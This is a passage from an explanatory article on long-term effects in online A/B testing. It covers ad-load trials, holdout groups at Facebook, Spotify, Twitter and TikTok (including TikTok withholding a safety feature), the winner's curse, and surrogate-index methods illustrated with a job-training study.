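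By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. The group with the heaviest ad load listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the lightest listened 1.8% more. The effects took 12 to 15 months to level off. If they grew exponentially toward their final level and were 95% complete after 13 months, their half-life was about three months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first month and 0.07% in the last, so a one-month test would have understated the damage by a factor of about three.

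More ads reduced listening from the start, so a large enough short test would have got the direction right. For the heaviest ad load, the first-month estimate implies a loss of about 0.8%. With 100,000 listeners in each group instead of 1.8 million or more, the uncertainty would have been roughly ±2.7 percentage points. The early loss would have been undetectable, and even the final loss would have been barely detectable.

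Fewer active days per listener accounted for 42% of the loss, and fewer active listeners for 40%. Only 18% came from shorter listening on active days, so a guardrail on daily listening time per active user would have missed most of the harm.

Pandora's listeners had been reacting to its usual ad load before anyone measured their full reaction. It is harder to say whether the company should have reduced that load, because more ads also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, and the researchers' agreement with the company prevented them from discussing what it should do. Less time on a service also does not necessarily mean that people value it less. Facebook users who see ads spend 9.4% less time there than a group that has seen almost none since 2013, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much money the two groups would want to give up Facebook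 for a month.

LinkedIn's study of ad density found a smaller long-term effect. LinkedIn's policy was to leave at least six items between ads in the mobile feed, and Yan and colleagues tested gaps from three to nine. A gap of three raised revenue and lowered both CTR and interactions with the feed. CTR then declined further as members learned, but by much less than the immediate drop. Most of the long-term effects had not levelled off when the researchers reported their results after about three months. Pandora's were also far from complete at that point. LinkedIn measured the denser alternatives before deciding whether to adopt any for everyone.

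The number of people who interacted with LinkedIn's feed showed a measurable long-term change beyond the initial effect, but the total number of interactions did not. Daily users generate most of the activity, and they adapted quickly. Less active members changed their behaviour more slowly, but they contribute too little to the total to affect it much. As at Pandora, a count of people was a better warning than a measure of activity.

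### Notifications, badges and rankings

In long experiments on other features, some effects reversed sign and others only faded. In a test that lasted more than a year, Facebook sent some people only the notifications it considered relevant. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. An ordinary two-week test would have made the filter look like a mistake. The control group presumably received the notifications Facebook was already sending. If so, the experiment showed that Facebook's existing policy was reducing use of the app.

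Pinterest tested badges, the small numbers that appear on an app's icon when something new is waiting. Badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the gain shrank to 2.5% in a test lasting over a year. A forecast based on the early result would have been almost three times too high, although the decision to use badges would have been the same. The Pinterest engineer who described the test, quoted in the Japanese post *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024), concluded that badges improved retention by turning some would-be marginal or dormant users into casual or core ones. Pinterest republished the engineer's account under a title about holdout groups, which suggests that badges were already live for most users. People may open an app just to clear the number, so the lasting rise in daily active users doesn't show that they welcomed the reminders.

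YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which lowered watch time before raising it, is the clearest case here of a company accepting an early loss. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to an account by YouTube's Goodrow that Doerr quoted in 2017. The three-month comparison used a holdout group, which implies that YouTube had launched the demotion for most users by then. The account is weaker evidence than the Pandora trial because it doesn't include the size of the eventual gain and YouTube was describing its own good decision.

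Bing's degraded-ranking experiment differs from all of these because Microsoft knew in advance that the treatment was worse. The worse ranking was not live for ordinary users, and the company had no plan to launch it. The test also ran for only 47 days, shorter than what is usually called a long-running experiment. It is useful as a check on the metrics. Sessions per user was slow to show even a deliberate loss of quality, so a subtler decline would probably take longer to detect or require many more users.

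### Lost cookies, lost users and cost

Cookies are a poor way to track people for months. Microsoft recommends using them only for short experiments because users who clear their cookies may land in the other group on their next visit. If 10% of users lost their cookies each month, 73% would still have their original ones after three months and 28% after a year. When a treatment group contains 1% of all users, almost everyone in it who clears their cookies leaves the group, and newcomers with little exposure to the treatment take their place. The learned effect then looks smaller than it is. Analysts can restrict the comparison to long-lived cookies, but people who never clear them may not be typical. Pandora and LinkedIn largely avoided the problem by assigning accounts, rather than cookies, to groups.

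Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that their results were an artefact of long-lived cookies, because ad quality predicted the size of the learned effects and there is no obvious reason why it should predict a fault in the cookies. They also checked that larger changes produced larger effects and that comparisons expected to show no effect showed none. This is good evidence that the learning was real, but it can't show that people who clear their cookies learn at the same rate.

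A website can avoid tracking people by randomising days instead of users. In 2017, Gwern switched his site's existing banner ads on and off in random two-day blocks for 288 days and measured total visits. The ads reduced traffic by an estimated 9.7%, and he removed them. This method can count visits lost because readers share fewer links, which an experiment on individual users would miss. But it is poorly suited to measuring slow learning, because the same readers experience both conditions and carry their habits from one block to the next.

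Users who leave create a different problem, known as survivorship bias. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, lists it among the main hazards of long tests, along with unstable cookies. If half of a service's users listen for ten hours a month and half for six, the average is eight. If extra ads then drive away half of the lighter listeners, the average among those who remain rises to about 8.7 hours. An analyst who looks only at active users would record an improvement, even though total listening has fallen by 19%.

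The solution is to keep everyone in the calculation and count those who leave as zero. Goli and colleagues did this for total listening time, which mattered because only 41% of the people in their trial were active in its final month. They caution that their figures for active listeners alone may understate the effect, since those who dislike ads most are likely to leave first. Google's measure of ads blindness has a similar gap, because someone who has stopped using the search engine sees no ads and clicks on none, so the loss doesn't appear in CTR.

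Long experiments also require engineers to keep two versions working and some users to go without the better one. Pandora estimated that the group with the heaviest ad load had about 9,000 fewer active listeners in the final month than it would have had with the usual number of ads. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies tend to reserve long tests for their most important changes and stop experiments early when the effects are very large. The published cases therefore provide little evidence about how the effects of ordinary changes develop.

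The change being tested may not stay the same for a year. Teams keep refining the feature during the test, and ranking algorithms retrain on new data, so the final result may reflect a series of versions. A company could prevent this by freezing the feature, but it would then spend a year measuring a version it no longer intended to use.

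## Holdout groups kept back from many changes

A holdout group avoids this problem by letting the product keep changing. The company sets aside a random group of users, withholds new launches from them for some months, and then compares them with users who received everything. The comparison measures the combined effect of the launches as they stood at the end.

### Building the group

Companies can withhold a single feature, one team's launches or almost every change from a holdout group. For a single feature, they can leave a few users out of the launch, or launch to everyone and restore the old version for a few. Engineers call a comparison that starts after the launch decision a backtest. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes an example in which experimenters chose new default settings for all users, then started a small experiment that randomly gave people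 the old or new defaults. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from a company that sells experimentation software, recommends backtests mainly for changes that users can't see, since people notice when a feature disappears.

Companies often use a team-wide holdout to set the team's goals. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically run these holdouts for 6 to 12 months. According to Statsig, most product teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1–5% of users at the start of each half-year. Six months later, they compare these users with everyone else, release them from the holdout and choose a new group. This cycle matches Facebook's performance reviews, so a team has less to gain from a launch whose benefit soon fades.

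Spotify's *Lesson 4*, part of a course on experimentation, describes a quarterly holdout that covers all the product changes in one or more parts of an app. The company chooses the holdout's size by calculating how many users the final comparison would need if it were an ordinary A/B test. A larger group gives a more precise answer but leaves fewer people for other experiments and makes more people wait for improvements. In the sessions example used earlier, where the standard deviation is 1.2 times the mean, a holdout of 100,000 users would measure the total effect to within about 0.7 percentage points either way, and a holdout of 10,000 to within 2.4 points. A service with a million users would have to withhold its launches from 10% of them to use the larger holdout.

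Every team then has to exclude the holdout users from its experiments and launches. If one team forgets, the comparison loses accuracy, so Spotify's software can make the exclusion compulsory. Spotify also warns teams against releasing a change to holdout users just because its effect seems small, though minor bug fixes and backend migrations generally go to everyone.

The company needs to choose each new group before the old one's quarter ends. In Spotify's example, a test planned on day 50 might run into the next quarter, so the company creates the second group that day, with no users from the first, and keeps both groups out of the test. The final comparison starts on day 91 and ends on day 121, when the first group receives all the changes it missed. Some of its members will have waited four months for a feature that launched in the first week.

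### Reading the result

The holdout is usually compared with the rest of the users, but Spotify's course recommends running an A/B test inside it. Half the group receives all the quarter's changes at once, and the other half stays on the old version for another three to four weeks. This gives the two groups being compared the same history, whereas people outside the holdout have also been exposed to the quarter's failed experiments. However, splitting the holdout doubles the uncertainty. With 100,000 users in the holdout, the margin in the sessions example grows from about 0.7 points to 1.5.

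The inside test also gives users only a few weeks to react. People who suddenly receive three months of changes may click around out of curiosity or confusion, and slow effects will barely have started. The table shows how much of the eventual effect each method would capture if effects approached their full size exponentially and, for the comparisons with other users, if the company launched changes at a steady rate until the day of measurement.

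| Method | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week test inside the holdout | 48% | 19% |
| Comparison with other users after 3 months | 58% | 28% |
| Comparison with other users after 6 months | 76% | 46% |
| Comparison with other users after 12 months | 88% | 67% |

A quarterly holdout is therefore good for measuring the combined effect of many launches but poor for measuring their long-term effects. Even the 12-month comparison includes some launches too recent for their long-term effects to have developed. A company could pause new launches until the effects develop, but few would. It could also keep the same holdout group for longer, but the people in it would miss out on the changes for longer too.

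### Why separate gains do not add up

If ten launches each raised revenue by 2% in their own tests, a team might expect a total gain of about 20%. The real total is usually lower, partly because the team launched the changes that looked best, and some looked good by luck.

Suppose a team tests 100 changes. Ten raise a metric by 1%, and the other 90 have no effect on it. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and the team launches every change whose estimate is significantly above zero, which means at least 0.98%. On average, the results are as follows.

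| | Number launched | Sum of estimated gains | True total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that help | 5.2 | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Changes that do nothing | 2.2 | 2.6% | 0% |
| All launches | 7.4 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The team reports almost twice the gain it has produced. Some of the excess comes from useless changes that passed by chance. The rest comes from useful changes, which had about an even chance of passing and passed mostly when error raised their estimates. The useful changes that passed have an average estimate of 1.4%, though each is really worth 1%. Each test was run correctly, and every estimate was unbiased before the team chose which changes to launch.

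This is a form of the winner's curse. Lee and Shen studied it at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse* (2018), and *MUSE* (2025) summarises their finding that adding up only the significant experiments can inflate the total. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of users. Having more users in each experiment reduces the bias. If the team in the example had four times as many users per experiment, it would report a gain of 11.2% against a true gain of 9.8%.

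A company can also correct the total statistically. Lee and Shen proposed one such correction, and *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, analyses another. The second correction pulls each estimate towards the average effect the company expects from its changes, and pulls noisy estimates furthest. The corrected total is unbiased if the company is right about how the true effects of its changes are distributed. A holdout doesn't depend on that assumption, but it takes months and also has sampling error.

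A holdout also measures how launches affect one another, which no correction to separate estimates can do. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* gives the example of a feature that raises clickthrough by 2% and a later layout change that partly cancels the increase. Two features may also attract the same clicks, so the second adds little once the first is live.

Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which experiments that were each positive had a negative combined effect over several months. Holdouts are meant to detect this kind of proxy divergence, and Spotify's did so after launch. Spotify doesn't give the number of cases or the size of the losses, so they are hard to weigh against the many quarters in which the launches presumably helped.

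Holdouts are particularly useful for detecting small losses that pass every guardrail. If a hundred launches each reduced sessions by 0.1%, a holdout of 100,000 would easily detect the combined 9.5% fall, but the company couldn't trace the fall to particular launches from the holdout alone.

### Facebook without its quality rules

The best-known reversal comes from Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", a random group of users. For this group, the company removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that lowered the position of low-quality posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the biggest effects came from removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

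A standard launch test would have made the quality terms look slightly bad for Facebook, although they apparently increased use in the long run. This fits what the experts in Sigerson and colleagues thought, which was that sign reversals are rare in general but more likely when a platform changes how it ranks content for quality. Facebook noticed the divergence after launch, when the terms were already live for most users. The holdout therefore gave the company a reason to keep a good policy, and only people in the holdout group experienced the worse one.

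The reason the effect reversed is less clear. People may have grown tired of clickbait and come back less often. But Facebook probably also improved its quality terms over those two years, so the gap may have widened because everyone else's feed got better. The reversal could have happened any time between the first month and the second year, so a half-yearly team holdout might not have caught it. The evidence is also second-hand. The one-month result comes from leaked internal documents and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report the size of the eventual loss.

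### Twitter's chronological feed

Twitter began ranking its feed by predicted engagement in 2016 and kept some users on a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several platforms at their workshop had kept similar groups, and all reported that users in them spent substantially less time on the platform and had lower retention, with effects lasting months or years.

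These results contrast with the Facebook case. If ranking by engagement had attracted people for a few months and then driven them away, a six-year holdout should have shown it. Instead, the long-term effect had the same sign as the short-term one. Facebook had also seen a short-term effect in a 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, where time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, time spent was down 20% on average over three months, although the feeds in the two tests may have differed.

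The comparison does not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because by 2022 Twitter's main feed also included many other improvements, such as filters for content quality. Posts shown to the chronological group were about 8% more likely to be classed by Twitter as "marginally abusive". But because people in that group saw about 38% fewer posts, their total exposure to such posts would still have been about a third lower (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). The ranked feed therefore looks safer only when measured by the share of posts that are abusive, rather than the number each person sees.

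Cunningham and colleagues add that these experiments measured only the feed's effects on readers. The ranked feed may also have changed what people posted, and the chronological group would have seen those posts too.

### Facebook without ads

According to Statsig, one of Facebook's most expensive holdouts is a group of users who have seen almost no ads since 2013. Facebook uses it to measure how much ads reduce engagement, a reduction the company has chosen to accept, and to isolate the effects of faults in the ad system.

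Because the group still exists, researchers can use it to study questions nobody had in mind in 2013. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much money people would want to give up Facebook for a month, and found no significant difference between those who saw ads and those who didn't. Their sample of about 53,000 people was large enough to detect a difference of about 10% in the median, so ads may still have reduced the value of the service by a smaller amount. The study also left out anyone who had already quit Facebook because of the ads. Companies can survey a holdout in the same way, as Facebook did after it changed its ranking in 2018.

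When Instagram introduced advertising, it showed few ads and needed a large holdout to detect their small effect. As the advertising business grew, so did the revenue lost to the holdout. Statsig reports that shrinking the group took months, required changes in several codebases, and risked spoiling the company's main evidence on the effect of its ads.

A holdout can also reveal a late gain. Facebook tested a prompt that invited viewers of game-streaming videos to join the streamer's community. After four weeks, more people had joined communities, but the business metrics had not moved. The team launched the prompt anyway with a small holdout, and after four months measured a double-digit increase in its main metrics. Statsig doesn't identify those metrics, and an increase that large is more plausible for the game-streaming product than for Facebook as a whole. A team relying only on the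 four-week test might have dropped the prompt.

### What blurs the comparison

A holdout becomes less reliable as the old and new versions of the product grow apart. Some changes to shared systems can't be withheld from anyone. For example, a recommendation model is trained on everybody's clicks, so holdout users receive recommendations shaped by how other people behave in the new product. The old version may also break. Statsig warns that a fault affecting only the holdout can ruin months of data if nobody notices, and recommends checking the group about once a month. Engineers also can't remove the old code for any of the launches until the holdout ends.

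Users also affect one another. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that operate between two people, such as a new kind of call, which work only if neither person is in the holdout. If a fraction *f* of users is in the holdout and a fraction *p* is in an experiment, being in the treatment group instead of the control group raises the share of a person's connections that have the feature by

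(1 − f)(1 − p/2)

With a 10% holdout and a very small experiment, a feature that would raise calls by 1% if everyone had it would appear to raise them by only about 0.9%, assuming that the effect is proportional to the share of connections. Analysts can recover the full effect by dividing the measured effect by 0.9. With a 1% holdout the distortion is trivial, which is another reason to keep the group small. For features such as shared document editing, Statsig suggests holding back whole organisations instead of individuals.

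Long holdouts can also provide a comparison that the company no longer needs. *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023) makes this point about marketing messages. A group that never receives messages can show whether sending them is better than sending none, but a company that has sent messages for years wants to know whether this month's system is better than last month's. Spotify's quarterly groups partly avoid this problem because each period starts from the version that was live at the end of the last one. However, a company that does this can't follow the same people for years, which is how Facebook found its reversal.

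The same paper warns against overfitting to the holdout. If managers repeatedly adjust the product and keep the changes that look good against one holdout group, they will eventually select for that group's random quirks, and the comparison will have the selection bias that the holdout was meant to expose.

Many companies apparently learn little from long-term holdouts. *SQR* (2018), a paper from LinkedIn, observes that most of them end "without any learning". It recommends them only where there is a specific reason to expect the effect to change, such as a feature that takes time to discover, or where a large gain will go into financial forecasts. This advice is sensible for holdouts on single features but less convincing for groups held back from many launches, because teams have no specific reason to expect small losses to accumulate.

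### TikTok's control group

Most holdout users miss out on conveniences, but in August 2026, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that TikTok had withheld a safety feature. The feature was meant to stop its recommendation algorithm from showing people long runs of similar harmful content. In a follow-up, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, the same reporter, Carville (2026), describes a confidential company document showing that TikTok switched the feature off for 10% of its US users, or about 15 million people. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, adds that this was a backtest lasting up to a year, which TikTok used to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less.

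One of those users was a 16-year-old from New York. TikTok's system selected him at random on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. The company later reviewed the 7,563 videos that his account received in his last two weeks. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them. TikTok wrote in the document that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design". It called the choice of how many users to affect a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure daily active users and other core metrics.

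No one can tell from a single case whether the safeguard would have saved him. The experiment could show whether the safeguard reduced exposure to harmful videos on average, but TikTok has not published the results. TikTok compiled its 14-page review in March 2023, more than a year after his death and, according to Stanciuc, only after Businessweek had asked about teenagers' safety. The experiment was designed to measure the safeguard's effect on engagement, which gave nobody a warning about what was happening to him.

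TikTok told Businessweek that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful content. It did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent on 19 August. In the US Senate (2026) letter, the senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but object that TikTok included minors and seemed to care most about engagement. In 13 questions, they ask for the full results, any risk assessment made beforehand, and a list of all US experiments since 2019 that withheld a protection, with a deadline of 1 September. A few days after the deadline, Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026) reported that Businessweek was publishing the document itself.

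There is a reasonable argument for some kind of control group. TikTok could not know in 2021 that the safeguard worked, and an ineffective safeguard can do harm if it reassures parents and regulators. Random assignment is the best way to find out whether a safeguard works. Medical researchers also withhold promising treatments from control groups, but they ask for consent, give children special protections, and often have an independent board that can stop the trial early. An engagement experiment on 15 million people who don't know they are in it has none of these protections unless the company adds them.

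The size of the group is the hardest part to defend. If TikTok's metric was as variable as the sessions metric used above, a holdout of 1%, or 1.5 million people, would have measured the effect to within about 0.19 percentage points. The 10% holdout would have narrowed this to about 0.06 points, but it left another 13.5 million people without the safeguard. *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that TikTok's own review recommended shrinking the group to less than 1%.

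Facebook's minimal integrity holdout raises the same problem, since it also exposed people to content that the company had decided to show less often. Yet it produced some of the best evidence that a platform can keep such protections without losing users in the long run. A company may need this kind of evidence to persuade its managers to keep a safeguard, which is a reason to run such a holdout on a small group of adults, with harm among the measured outcomes and a rule for stopping early.

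### Proposals to require holdouts

Companies decide which holdouts to run and which results to publish. Facebook let outside researchers study its no-ads group, but the public learned of the minimal integrity holdout through a leak and of TikTok's control group through litigation. Some researchers therefore want regulators to use holdouts.

*Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) proposes that platforms use the holdouts their product teams already keep to measure their products' effects on public health. Teams would compare the holdout with other users on health measures as well as the usual engagement metrics. One comparison could cover, for example, all the changes a platform made to its recommendation algorithm in a quarter. The company could then offset a harmful change with a beneficial one, and regulators would not have to approve each decision. The proposal is inexpensive compared with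 other regulation because much of the engineering already exists.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wants platforms to run holdouts for 12 months and publish the results, and it has drafted a model bill. With a half-life of 90 days, a 12-month comparison would capture about 67% of the eventual effect, compared with 28% for a quarterly one. Publication would also reveal some cases that companies now have no reason to report.

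The most difficult objection, as TikTok's experiment suggests, is that a compulsory holdout covering every change would force platforms to withhold new safety features from some users for a year. A law could exempt safety features or exclude minors, but regulators would then learn least about the protections and people they are most concerned about. The law would also have to define a safety feature, and companies would have an incentive to use the label for changes they didn't want to measure.

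Serious harms may also be too rare to detect with a holdout group. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a holdout of 100,000 will contain about 100 cases, and chance alone could move that number by 20 either way. The launches would have to change the rate by almost 30% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A larger holdout would be more sensitive, but it would leave more people on the old version. Smaller platforms could not assemble such a group without withholding changes from a large share of their users.

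LinkedIn's experience suggests that if the law required companies to run holdouts, they could produce many reports from which regulators learned little. A law could reduce this risk by specifying in advance which outcomes to measure and requiring companies to include every product change, as Spotify advises its customers to do. Even then, a regulator who saw a bad result would know only that a year of launches had done harm overall. To find the cause, the company would have to withdraw features one at a time or in groups and test them again, which a law requiring only the holdout would not make it do.

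## Surrogate indices: predicting long-term effects from short-term data

Holdouts and long-running experiments take months, so a company that wants a warning before launch has to predict the long-term effect from a week or two of data, as Lyft does with its guardrail forecasts. Medical researchers faced this problem earlier and worked out when such a prediction can be trusted.

### Surrogates in medicine

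A drug trial may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that responds sooner, such as tumour size. They call this a surrogate, a short-term outcome used to estimate a treatment's effect on a long-term one.

Heart patients with ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat, are more likely to die of cardiac causes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts how a drug won approval because it reduced these arrhythmias. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave heart-attack survivors either an anti-arrhythmic drug or a placebo. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) who took flecainide or encainide had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) who took a placebo. The trial had enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress,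 so the extra deaths occurred among people for whom the surrogate had improved. Researchers noticed this divergence between arrhythmias and deaths after the drug's approval, which is the equivalent of a launch on an online platform.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate. A test of the treatment's effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. In practice, this means that the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment, so patients with the same surrogate values should have the same risk of death whether or not they took the drug. Arrhythmias failed this criterion even though they predicted deaths well.

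### From several surrogates to one prediction

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, extend Prentice's idea to several surrogates at once. For an online experiment, their method has three steps:

1. Take old data on users whose long-term outcome is already known, and fit a model that predicts this outcome from their short-term behaviour and background characteristics.
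2. Apply the model to every user in the new experiment, using the short-term behaviour recorded during the test.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

The prediction is called the surrogate index. In symbols, it is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

or the average long-term outcome, Y, among people in the old data with short-term outcomes s and background characteristics x. If the model is linear, the calculation is very simple. Analysts multiply the treatment effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient in the old data, then add up the results.

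Suppose a company tests more frequent notifications, which raise first-week visits by 0.10 per user. In past data, each additional first-week visit was associated with 0.6 more active weeks over the following year. The index therefore predicts a long-term gain of 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 active weeks per user. With more surrogates, such as searches and messages sent, the model would also estimate how much weight to give each one. Without the model, a team whose change raises visits but lowers searches has to use its own judgement to weigh one against the other. Google's model of ad quality used a similar idea, but was fitted to the results of whole long-term studies instead of data on individual users.

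### The three assumptions

The index gives the correct average effect if three assumptions hold. Let W be a person's group (treatment or control), and let P be the sample they belong to (the new experiment or the old data). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same".

- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, within the experiment. The bracket contains each person's outcomes without and with the treatment. Random assignment guarantees that these don't influence who gets the change.
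- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, within the experiment. Among users with the same short-term behaviour and background, those in the treatment and control groups have the same long-term prospects. This is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of surrogates.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. A given pattern of short-term behaviour leads to the same long-term outcome in the experiment as it did in the old data. The old data must also include people who behaved like those in the experiment, or the model will have nothing to learn from.

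An A/B test guarantees the first assumption but not the other two. Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the long-term outcome in a way that the surrogates don't capture. It can also fail when the surrogates capture every effect of the treatment, if something unmeasured affects both the surrogates and the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report that experts from online platforms expect this kind of confounding. For example, people with more free time visit more this week and are also more likely to still be using the platform next year. A notification may produce an extra visit without giving anyone more free time, so that visit may not predict long-term use as well as other visits do.

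Using several surrogates makes the assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school programme that raises pupils' later wages by improving their mathematical, language and social skills. A maths test alone would miss two of these routes. However, even a large set of surrogates may miss some of the routes by which a treatment affects the long-term outcome.

Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications before the experiment's long-term outcome is observed. The team therefore can't check them during the test, and the index can be badly wrong without anything in the data looking unusual.

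### The surrogate paradox

Return to the notifications, and suppose that they also annoy people. Some users put up with them for a few weeks and then delete the app, which directly lowers the average by 0.08 active weeks. The true effect is

0.10 × 0.6 − 0.08 = −0.02

The index predicted +0.06. This is a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. It can happen even when the old data are accurate and the measured increase in visits is real. A larger experiment would estimate the 0.10 more precisely but would not reduce the error of 0.08.

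*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging whether a surrogate could mislead like this. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the notifications do. Another is whether confounding might explain why the surrogate is correlated with the outcome. If most of the 0.6 reflects free time, and a visit caused by a notification adds only 0.1 active weeks, the benefit shrinks to 0.01 and even slight annoyance will outweigh it.

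The remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in the people for whom the surrogate matters. Suppose half of the users are regulars, who will stay whatever happens, and half are occasional users, for whom each visit is worth 1.2 active weeks. The average value of a visit is then 0.6 active weeks. Notifications raise visits by 0.30 among regulars and lower them by 0.10 among occasional users, so average visits rise by 0.10. The index predicts a gain of 0.06 active weeks, but the regulars gain nothing and the occasional users lose 0.12, for an average loss of 0.06. The company could avoid this error by letting the model give a visit a different value for each type of user, but only if it already suspected that the two groups differed.

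A surrogate can still be useful when it doesn't capture all of a treatment's harms. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that if a cancer drug carries a risk of lethal toxicity unrelated to the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict larger gains in survival. But if toxicity rises in proportion to the improvement, patients may gain nothing. Notifications could easily follow the second pattern, because the more insistent ones that bring people back also annoy them more.

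### Why the error bars are narrow

The surrogate index usually has much smaller error bars than the long-term outcome. Whether someone is still using an app next year depends on many things besides their behaviour this week, such as a new job or a broken phone. These differ by chance between the treatment and control groups, which adds noise to the measured outcome. The index leaves them out because it contains only the part of the outcome that short-term behaviour predicts.

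If the old dataset is very large, the standard error shrinks according to a simple rule:

standard error of index = √R² × standard error of real outcome

where R² is the share of the variation in the long-term outcome that the surrogates explain. With an R² of 10%, the standard error falls to 32% of its former size. A company would need ten times as many users to get the same precision from the real outcome.

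Suppose that the number of active weeks in a year has a standard deviation of 17. With 640,000 users per group, the standard error of the estimated effect on active weeks is about 0.03. If the company waited a year and the estimate equaled the true effect of −0.02, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to +0.04, and the team couldn't tell whether notifications had helped or harmed. With an R² of 10%, the index would give an interval from 0.04 to 0.08 after a week. This interval excludes the true effect and makes a harmful change look like a clear success. If the company used the index as a guardrail, the change would pass any non-inferiority test.

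The same rule means that poor surrogates produce the narrowest intervals. A surrogate that explained none of the variation would give an estimate of zero with an interval of zero width. Sigerson and colleagues warn about this and note that the intervals cover sampling error but not bias from confounding. They add that people can lose a great deal of trust in the method when a precise forecast turns out to be wrong.

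In an earlier version of their paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) said that it can be better to discard the long-term data even when they are available. If surrogacy holds exactly, any variation in the long-term outcome that the surrogates don't predict is unrelated to the treatment, so dropping it makes the estimate more precise. But the long-term data are also the only way to check whether surrogacy holds.

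### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme in 1980s California that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Researchers followed both groups for 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that time, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

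To see whether early data could have predicted this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results. The old data covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and the researchers ignored who had received the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a simpler forecast, which assumes that the average effect on employment so far will hold for all nine years. Standard errors are in brackets.

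| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 (1.2) | 6.4 (1.2) |

The index's estimate from six quarters of data was very close to the true effect and had half the standard error. The simpler forecast was almost double the true effect because the programme's effect faded. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the true gain was $249.

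With one quarter of data, however, the index gave a narrow 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far below the true effect of 6.4. An analyst at the time would have had no statistical reason to distrust it. The 2019 version suggests testing the index on outcomes that arrive fairly soon before relying on it for distant ones. For example, a platform could predict fourth-week visits from first-week data, then wait three weeks to check. This would catch an index whose predictions were already wrong by the fourth week, but not one whose predictions fail only over longer periods.

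Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions because they had the nine-year outcomes. When they used surrogates from one quarter, people in the programme still had employment rates 5.2 percentage points higher than people in the control group with the same surrogates and background, which clearly violates surrogacy. With surrogates from six quarters, the gap was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

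The comparability assumption did worse. When the test used six quarters of surrogates, employment rates in Riverside were about 1.1 percentage points lower than among similar people elsewhere, a significant difference. The index was still accurate. Such a gap biases the index only if it varies with the surrogates, because a gap that is the same for everyone disappears when analysts subtract one group's average from the other's. The test didn't check whether the gap varied.

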